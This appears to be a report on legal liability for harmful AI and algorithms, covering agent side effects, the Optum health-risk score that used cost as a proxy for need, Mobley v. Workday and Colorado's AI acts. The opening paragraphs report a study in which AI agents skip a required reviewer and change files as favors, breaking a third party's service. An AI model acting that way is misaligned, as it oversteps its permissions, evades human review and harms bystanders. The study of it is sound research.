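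Agents can also cause harm by interacting, even when each stays within its own permissions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob. Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob may edit, and such requests are supposed to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer is unavailable, Bob makes the change as a favor, and it breaks a service belonging to a third party, Dave. In the paper's experiments, agents did such favors in more than half of the runs, although nobody had told them to cooperate or rewarded them for it.

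Choudhury and colleagues faced a choice like the one the box-moving robot's designer faced. They could forbid agents to change anything outside their own tasks, which would rule out harmless favors as well as harmful ones. Or they could allow favors and give agents feedback about the damage to others. They noted that such feedback may lead agents to choose safer favors but cannot ensure that they do. Here the deployer that combined the agents and set up the review process may be better able to prevent the harm than the developer of the underlying model. Harm may also begin with people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses misuse of a system that works exactly as intended and unsafe decisions by organizations under competitive pressure.

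An incomplete objective is often harmless. If the vase stands in a corner that the robot never visits, leaving it out of the reward makes no difference. Krakovna and colleagues scored their robots from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the best. A robot with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test, because it could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. The same robot scored 0.98 in the test with the vase on the conveyor belt. Some robots with badly chosen penalties scored 0 in these tests, because they took away the sushi or put the rescued vase back to be smashed. A plaintiff who argues that a developer should have added a safety term to an objective would therefore need to show that the term would have made the system safer overall.

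## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

The robot that broke the vase had an incomplete objective, but an objective can also measure the wrong thing. Developers often can't directly measure what they care about, so they train a system to predict a stand-in, or proxy. One commercial algorithm in the United States used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed, so it favored White patients over equally sick Black patients.

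In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to the inputs, objective and results of the health-care algorithm they studied. They did not name the developer, but Morse identified it as the health-services company Optum in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Hospitals and insurers use such tools to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

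### Equal scores, unequal health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. For patients above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider the program. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' actual illnesses and costs in the predicted year.

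At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

The algorithm did not use race, and it did well at what its developer had designed it to do, which was to predict total medical spending. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Every patient in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to poorer access to transport, competing demands from jobs and child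 care, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

Whether this was a specification failure depends on what the program was for. Obermeyer and colleagues called it reasonable to predict cost, since one aim was to save money, and the rest of the industry made the same choice. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. However, the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. The programs also do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in the hospital, so even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

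### Changing the target

A label is the outcome that a system learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in their labels, then looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
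| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group with the highest scores. The algorithm became better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones. This would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff who had to show a reasonable alternative design, because the alternative used the same data and training method.

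The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The figure measures the size of the disparity rather than what a new label would achieve, because the simulation used how ill people turned out to be, which no algorithm could have known in advance.

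The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data. At the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the developer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. The hospital's doctors had such information, but it made little difference to the share of Black patients in the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

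Under the design-failure approach, the developer must choose a target that matches the stated purpose, compare the scores with direct measures of health in each group, and retrain the algorithm if the two diverge. In a negligence case before 2019, Optum could have argued that it followed the practice of its whole industry. That defense is weaker now that a published study has described the fault and an inexpensive repair.

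### Paying the patients whom the score passed over

The patients also fit the definition of people who bear an externality, because the developer sold the algorithm to health systems and insurers and the patients had no part in the sale. Under the external-cost approach, someone should compensate the patients who missed a place in the program because of the score.

It would be very hard to work out who they are. For most patients above the 55th percentile, a higher score would only have prompted a doctor to consider them, and the doctor might have said no. The answer also depends on the replacement label, since an algorithm that predicts avoidable costs selects different people from one that predicts chronic conditions. Nobody knows how much any one patient would have gained. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that hospitals do not estimate the program's effect on individuals and assume that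 the neediest patients benefit most.

Suppose the score wrongly excluded 100 patients, and the program would have kept ten of them out of the hospital. Each patient could show only a 10% chance that being excluded put them there. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 100 would lose their cases even though ten of them were harmed.

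A charge based on the whole group would avoid this problem. If a regulator charged $100 for each excess chronic condition in the national data, the developer would owe about $4.9 million with the old label and about $0.8 million with the new one. The developer would have a reason to change the label and then keep reducing the remaining 7,758 excess conditions, whereas changing the label might be enough to satisfy a duty to use a reasonable one. But the $100 figure is arbitrary, and a charge paid to the state would not help the patients.

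Compensating patients who had gone without care would therefore require the developer to preserve old scores, help identify and notify those patients, and pay them or contribute to a fund. Changing the label from cost to a measure of need would correct next year's scores but would not help these patients, so a full response would need both compensation and a new label.

### What remains when the target is right

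A better label can't remove every disparity. The number of recorded chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need, because people who rarely see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed. A mathematical limit would also remain even if the hospital could measure need perfectly after the fact.

Suppose a hospital scores two groups of 100 patients each. In group A, 50 patients will need the program, and in group B, 35 will. In both groups, 80% of patients with a high score and 20% of patients with a low score will need it. Statisticians call such a score calibrated because patients with the same score have the same chance of needing the program, whichever group they belong to.

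| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 50, of whom 40 need the program | 25, of whom 20 need it |
| Patients with a low score | 50, of whom 10 need the program | 75, of whom 15 need it |
| Patients in need whom the score misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Patients not in need whom the score selects | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

A patient in need is more than twice as likely to be missed in group B as in group A, although the score contains no error that a developer could correct by treating the groups alike. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relationship:

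*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group in need. *PPV* is the share of high scorers who are in need. *FNR* is the share of people in need whom the score misses, and *FPR* is the share of people not in need whom it selects. If *PPV* is 0.8 in both groups but *p* differs, the groups cannot have both the same *FNR* and the same *FPR*.

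Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take many values. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people in need, and equal average scores across groups for people not in need. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and it can approximately meet them only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof covers any method of scoring, so it would still apply if a committee of doctors replaced the algorithm.

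The hospital could still equalize the share of patients in need whom it misses. To miss only 20% of them in group B, it would have to find eight more among the low scorers. Only one low scorer in five needs the program, so it would have to admit about 40 of them. It would then admit 65 patients from group B, of whom 43% would need the program, compared with 80% in group A. The hospital would have to pay for the 40 extra places or take them from other patients.

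Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. Both findings could be true because the two groups in the data reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

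With COMPAS, members of the group with the higher base rate more often face a penalty they did not deserve. In health care, a high score brings help, and the main harm is missing someone who is sick. The Black patients in the hospital study had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses and the White patients 1.20, so Black patients, like group A, have the higher base rate. If a calibrated score of need replaced the cost score, it would probably miss sick White patients somewhat more often than sick Black patients.

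Bad labels may also produce a difference in base rates. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. A developer should therefore check the label before accepting unequal error rates as unavoidable. Once the label is sound, the design-failure approach helps less, because no alternative design satisfies every standard of fairness. The developer can report the error rates for each group, but someone has to decide which errors matter most. Often the hospital will decide, since it sets the cutoff and the number of places. Money is more useful at this stage than it was for repairing the label, because it can pay for extra places, which would leave fewer sick people without help.

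### Practice and law since 2019

Eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The researchers offered free help to other organizations that wanted to remove bias from their algorithms. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested its own risk model with a similar method, comparing the number of chronic conditions among Black and White people with similar scores. It lacked the data to compare how severe those conditions were.

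Checking the prediction target has since become a standard recommendation. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool, AEquity, on the same choice between cost and illness. With a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, the tool could identify the label that produced the least bias, so a developer could run the check before training a full model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) warns that the cost label would have passed conventional tests of validity, since cost is easy to measure and reliably predicts the use of care. On this view, the developer has to ask whether the proxy is ethically acceptable as well as accurate.

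The choice of inputs matters too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returned to the hospital case to examine which risk factors a score should include when its label is biased. Distance from a clinic, for example, might improve a forecast of spending because people who live far away get less care, but it would make the score a worse guide to how sick they are.

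Under a 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), hospitals, other providers and insurers must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The algorithm in the 2019 study excluded race but used age and sex, so this duty would apparently cover it. But the fault was in its label, which was cost, and a hospital that looked only at the inputs would not have found it. HHS guidance suggests that hospitals ask vendors about input variables and read published research, where they would now find the problem with using cost.

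In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The list of voided provisions published in June (Federal Register, 2026) does not include the section on decision tools, and HHS announced that it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination.

The following month, HHS ended disparate-impact liability, which covers neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, and a cost label chosen because the whole industry used it is poor evidence of intent. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so LeadingAge, an association of aging-services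 providers, concluded that they now effectively have no recourse under that law. The 2024 rule is based on a different statute, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, but that section takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so lawyers may dispute whether it still covers unintended disparities.

Developers of certified health software have a separate duty to give users information about predictive tools in a "model card", which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from the HHS office responsible for health technology, would remove this requirement in order to reduce costs for developers and providers. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. A card that stated what a model predicts would let a hospital see that a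 score of "need" was a forecast of spending, which the hospital would otherwise have to know to ask about.

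## Workday and bias in hiring software

Job applicants have far less data than Obermeyer and colleagues had on the health-care score. A rejected applicant usually gets a short email that doesn't reveal whether a person or a program made the decision, or how applicants of another age or race fared. *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, is the first lawsuit to challenge AI screening software broadly, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). After almost four years, the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates against anyone.

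### What the applicants allege

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. In June 2021 he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), the agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued Workday in February 2023.

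Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it, was qualified for them, and got none. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* recounts that some rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of his application. Judge Rita Lin thought the number and timing of the rejections made it plausible that the software had rejected him automatically.

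The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, uses Workday's own account to describe a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The applicants allege that another feature learns which kinds of people an employer disfavors and recommends fewer of them. They say its algorithms learn only from the employer's current staff, so it would reproduce any existing imbalance in that staff.

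Workday told the court that this second feature only connects employers to other companies' tools. It also says that employers choose which AI features to switch on and make the hiring decisions themselves. In a statement to HR Dive (2026), the company added that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the tools could still be biased, as the health-care algorithm was without using race. A graduation year indicates an applicant's age, and a gap in employment may indicate an illness.

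### Why a software vendor may be liable

Federal discrimination laws mainly restrict employers, and Workday employed none of these applicants. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 partly for that reason. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. But she accepted that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent can be independently liable if employers have delegated to it some of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants.

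Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a cutoff, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer chose the rule. Mobley alleges that Workday's software recommends some applicants and rejects others using criteria the employer did not choose. A developer's legal responsibility therefore grows as its product takes over more of the employer's decision.

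In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. The group, called a collective, covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend to the employer. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin answered that a large number of alleged victims was no reason to leave them uninformed. At this stage Mobley had only to plausibly allege a common policy, and the ruling's only effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the case.

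Judge Lin ruled in March 2026 that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, from practices with a discriminatory effect. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, but in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act go ahead. Workday had argued that the Act could not cover people outside California who were applying for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed because the applicants allege that Workday designs and operates the tools at its California headquarters, and a state may regulate conduct within its borders wherever the victims live. Lin also held that an agent is directly liable under California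 law for its own part in hiring, so the applicants do not have to prove a claim against Workday's customers first. She kept a claim that the tools screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as medical leave, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the lawyers had not asked permission to add it.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If accurate,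 that comparison would weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections, though similar experiences among people who chose to join a lawsuit are weak evidence of rejection rates among all applicants. Lin will hear both motions in March 2027.

### Disparate impact in three steps

Without the claims of intentional discrimination, the case depends on disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court adopted this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

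In 1991, Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a case. The applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

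Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 55 in each group would do the work well. The employer's screening model passes 40 people from group A and 60 from group B, so group A's pass rate is 0.67 times group B's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of a disparity. This is only a rule of thumb. If only ten people from each group had applied, and four from group A and six from group B had passed, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the difference.

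The employer replies that the model is useful for hiring because it judges 160 of the 200 applicants correctly. The applicants then produce another model that is just as accurate.

| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants who pass | 40 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Group B applicants who pass | 60 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Ratio of the pass rates | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Good workers rejected in group A | 20 | 12 |
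| Good workers rejected in group B | 5 | 8 |
| Poor workers passed in both groups | 15 | 20 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 160 | 160 |

Both models make 40 mistakes, but the current model's mistakes fall much more heavily on good workers in group A. The parties could still dispute whether the alternative is equally effective. It rejects five fewer good workers but passes five more poor ones, so the employer has ten more people to interview. An employer that struggles to fill its jobs might prefer the alternative, while one with few recruiters might not.

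The search for a less discriminatory alternative resembles the risk-utility test for a design defect, because in both the plaintiff needs to explain what the defendant could have built instead. If an employer can justify a model and nobody can find a fairer one that serves the employer equally well, the disparity is lawful. A jury in a product case, by contrast, may decide that better safety justifies some extra expense.

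Evidence of a less discriminatory model would help the applicants more with their race and sex claims than with Mobley's age claim, which 15,000 people have joined. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer can justify an age disparity by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory method was available.

### Searching among equally accurate models

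Alternatives like the one in the table are common. Computer scientists have found that many models can predict the same outcome about equally well while disagreeing about individuals, which they call model multiplicity. A developer may get a different model by changing the input variables, the training method or even the random numbers that start the training. Accuracy depends only on how many mistakes a model makes, so two models with the same accuracy can differ in which people they get wrong. Developers therefore have a choice of models even when they keep the same prediction target, though changing the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, can reduce a disparity further.

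A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the fairer of two equally accurate models and will probably never find it. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that companies have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models in employment, housing and credit. In court, a company defending a model that produces a disparity would have to show that it had searched for alternatives before using the model. They also wanted new regulations to require companies to search for less discriminatory models and adopt the ones they find.

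Their proposal would move much of the work from the applicants to the company, which has better access to the evidence. The applicants in the Workday case, for example, asked for the results of the company's bias tests, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she held that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because she found that Workday did not control it. Workday now argues that the applicants' expert failed to analyze age, although the data they obtained did not include anyone's age.

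Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. Under Beeler's ruling, it can say so without showing the results. If a company had to prove it had searched, it would need to disclose at least part of its testing to defend itself.

One objection is that searching costs money and has no natural end, since a developer can always train another model. Black and colleagues ask only for reasonable effort, and a vendor can spread the cost over many customers. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. But a shared model may affect each employer's applicants differently. If one employer passes 40 of 100 people from group A and 60 of 100 from group B, and another does the reverse, the ratio of the groups' combined pass rates is 1. Stanford research mentioned in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools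 on notice* (Sellers, 2026) found that a tool can pass an overall audit while systematically screening out Black applicants. A vendor would therefore have to check its models employer by employer, which costs more and requires the customers' cooperation.

Another objection is that an improvement may vanish on new data. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, all of which would pass 45% of group A and 60% of group B in the long run. The developer tests each one on a different sample of 100 applicants from each group. Chance will typically move the measured gap about 7 percentage points away from the true gap of 15, and the luckiest of the 100 models will probably show no gap at all. If the developer picks that model, the gap will return when real people apply. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas identified this problem in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* and concluded that courts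 need a standard of reasonableness as well as a numerical definition. The developer can guard against the problem by testing the chosen model again on applicants not used in the search. With 10,000 from each group, chance would typically move the measured gap by less than one point.

The most serious legal objection concerns protected traits. A developer can't compare results by race or age without knowing or estimating the race or age of the people in its data. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes an earlier dispute over evidence in which Workday said it had no information on group membership for the data it had used to evaluate bias. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race, but a developer can use race to compare models without using it to judge applicants, by leaving race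 out of every model and applying the chosen one to everyone.

Critics reply that choosing a model for its racial results is still a decision based on race. They rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A developer that compares models before anyone applies has a good case that it is doing this, while one that replaces a model after seeing who passed is closer to New Haven's position.

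### The federal opinion of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, sided with the critics. It told the EEOC that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines, including those from 1978, were unconstitutional. The office reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

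They read each of the three steps in the employer's favor. Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to do so. The applicants must then offer an alternative that serves that purpose just as well, taking cost into account. In the worked example, the current model would easily count as justified, and the ten extra interviews might be enough to rule out the alternative.

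The opinion may also discourage employers from looking for models with smaller disparities. The Office of Legal Counsel treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity as evidence of intentional discrimination. But it also treats a neutral change made to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. In the example, two fewer people from group B would pass under the alternative model, so an employer that had looked for such a model could face an accusation whether or not it adopted it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

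The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds the EEOC, but it is not a court ruling and does not change legislation, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private lawsuits and state-law claims can still proceed. Mobley's lawsuit is private, its age and disability claims rest on statutes other than Title VII, and its California claims rest on state law. The federal race and sex claims are more vulnerable because judges might find the opinion's argument persuasive, though they don't have to follow it. The opinion draws heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed a similar rule about discriminatory results in voting law.

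An employer that stops testing may also weaken its defense under state law. Under California employment regulations in effect since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim over automated hiring tools.

### Paying applicants or changing the model

Suppose the employer in the example hires ten people at random from those who pass. Group A would get 4 of the jobs on average under the current model and about 4.73 under the alternative, so its 100 applicants together lose about 0.73 of a job. If each job is worth $55,000 more to an applicant than the next-best option, the group loses about $40,000, or $400 per applicant. An employer or developer that had to pay this sum for every ten jobs would have a strong reason to look for the alternative.

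Courts do not normally divide damages in this way. Lin suggested that a trial could first decide for the whole group whether the software discriminates and whether Workday must change it, and then consider damages person by person. To win an order changing the software, applicants need only show that they competed on unequal terms and intend to apply again, but their qualifications may matter once they ask for money. Under Title VII, a successful disparate-impact claim may bring lost pay but not damages for distress. An applicant who had a small chance at each of a hundred jobs would struggle to prove that they lost any particular one.

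Discrimination is also an unusual external cost. An employer that rejects one applicant generally hires another, so the applicants' total income may be unchanged. Since the two models in the example are equally accurate, a Pigouvian tax based only on lost output would be close to zero. The legal wrong lies in how the employer distributes chances among applicants, and a duty to search for and test fairer models addresses this directly. Under such a duty, Workday would compare models before release, test the chosen one on new applicants and at individual employers, and keep records that a court could examine.

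As with the health-care score, a better model would help only future applicants. It would not give Mobley the pay he says he lost on jobs he has applied for since 2017. To compensate him, someone would have to work out which of those jobs a fairer model would have helped him get.

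## Colorado's two AI laws on discrimination

The applicants suing Workday rely mainly on laws written for employers. Colorado's legislature has twice set duties for the companies that build software like Workday's. In 2024 it required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. In May 2026, before that act had taken effect, it passed a replacement that mainly requires developers to inform their customers. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

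### The 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as a decision on a job, a loan, housing or insurance. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which meant unlawful differential treatment or impact. A developer could therefore breach the duty without intending to disadvantage anyone. The standard resembled negligence, but the duty applied even if no victim came forward with an injury.

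The act also required a developer to give each deployer a summary of the training data, a description of the foreseeable risks of discrimination, and an account of how it had evaluated the system before release and tried to reduce those risks. The developer had to publish a summary of how it managed the risks. If the developer learned from its own tests that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, or received a credible report from a deployer that it had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

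Deployers had their own duty of reasonable care. Most needed a risk-management program and an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination. They had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial modification, using information from the developer. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. In an enforcement case, a court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the act's section on developers and any additional rules. The attorney general could rebut this presumption. Developers also had a reason to look for their own mistakes, because they had a defense if they found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk-management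 framework.

### The 2026 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. Judge Lin similarly distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet.

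The two acts place quite different obligations on a developer.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks | None in the act, though other discrimination laws still apply |
| Evaluation before release | Must describe to deployers how it evaluated the system and reduced discrimination | No equivalent requirement |
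| Risks to disclose to deployers | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Other information for deployers | Training data, proper use, and material for impact assessments | Training data, proper use, monitoring, human review, and material for notices to consumers |
| Public statement | Must summarize how it manages risks of discrimination | None |
| When it discovers discrimination | Must tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days | Must tell deployers of changes to known limitations within a reasonable time |
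| Correcting a violation | Has a defense if it finds and fixes the violation itself and follows a recognized framework | Usually has 60 days after a notice from the attorney general |

Under the 2026 act, a deployer must notify people before using the technology on them, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and to explain how to get more information. The person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system.

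The attorney general is still the only one who can enforce these duties. The 60-day cure period applies only if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, and it isn't required for knowing or repeated violations. The cure provision expires on January 1, 2030.

Many health-care tools fall outside these duties because the duties generally do not apply to Colorado hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law, or to companies providing services to those hospitals, except in employment decisions. A developer selling a score like Optum's to a Colorado hospital might therefore have no duty under the act to disclose that the score predicts cost.

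### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

The 2026 act states that developers as well as deployers may be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and that courts must divide fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for, and only to the extent that the technology materially influenced the unlawful decision. If an employer ignores the developer's instructions and uses a hiring tool to choose whom to lay off, the employer is responsible for that choice.

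Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $50,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%. The developer's share is $30,000 and the employer's is $20,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect the whole award from either one. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may receive only $20,000, unless existing law makes the employer pay the rest.

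Developers and deployers also cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own discriminatory acts onto each other. Without this rule, a large vendor could require every customer to cover its share of any damages, and would then have less reason to improve its model. The vendor may still buy insurance or raise its prices. But fixing the model would reduce the damages it expects to pay, so this part of the act gives developers some of the incentive that the external-cost approach aims for. (It isn't a pure price, because discrimination remains unlawful even for a company willing to pay.)

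### From release to a rejected applicant

Suppose a developer is about to release the current hiring model from the Workday example, which passes two people from group A for every three from group B. An equally accurate alternative would close most of that gap.

Under the 2024 act, the developer would have had to evaluate the model for discrimination, or at least explain to employers how it had done so. A disparity of this size is foreseeable in hiring software. The attorney general could have argued that a developer that ignored the alternative had not used reasonable care. The employer would have assessed the model before using it and every year afterward. If either company had later discovered discrimination, it would have had to report it.

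A rejected applicant would have received the principal reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible. If she suspected discrimination, she could have complained to the attorney general, who could have demanded the developer's documentation. The documents the attorney general obtained would have been exempt from open-records requests. She could not have sued under the act, so she would have needed another discrimination law to seek compensation herself.

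Under the 2026 act, the developer can release the same model without testing it for discrimination. It has to disclose only known risks, so a developer that has not measured the disparity may have nothing to report. This could discourage testing, because a developer that discovers the disparity must tell its customers, and its records may later help an applicant's lawyer. However, not knowing about the disparity is no defense to a disparate-impact claim.

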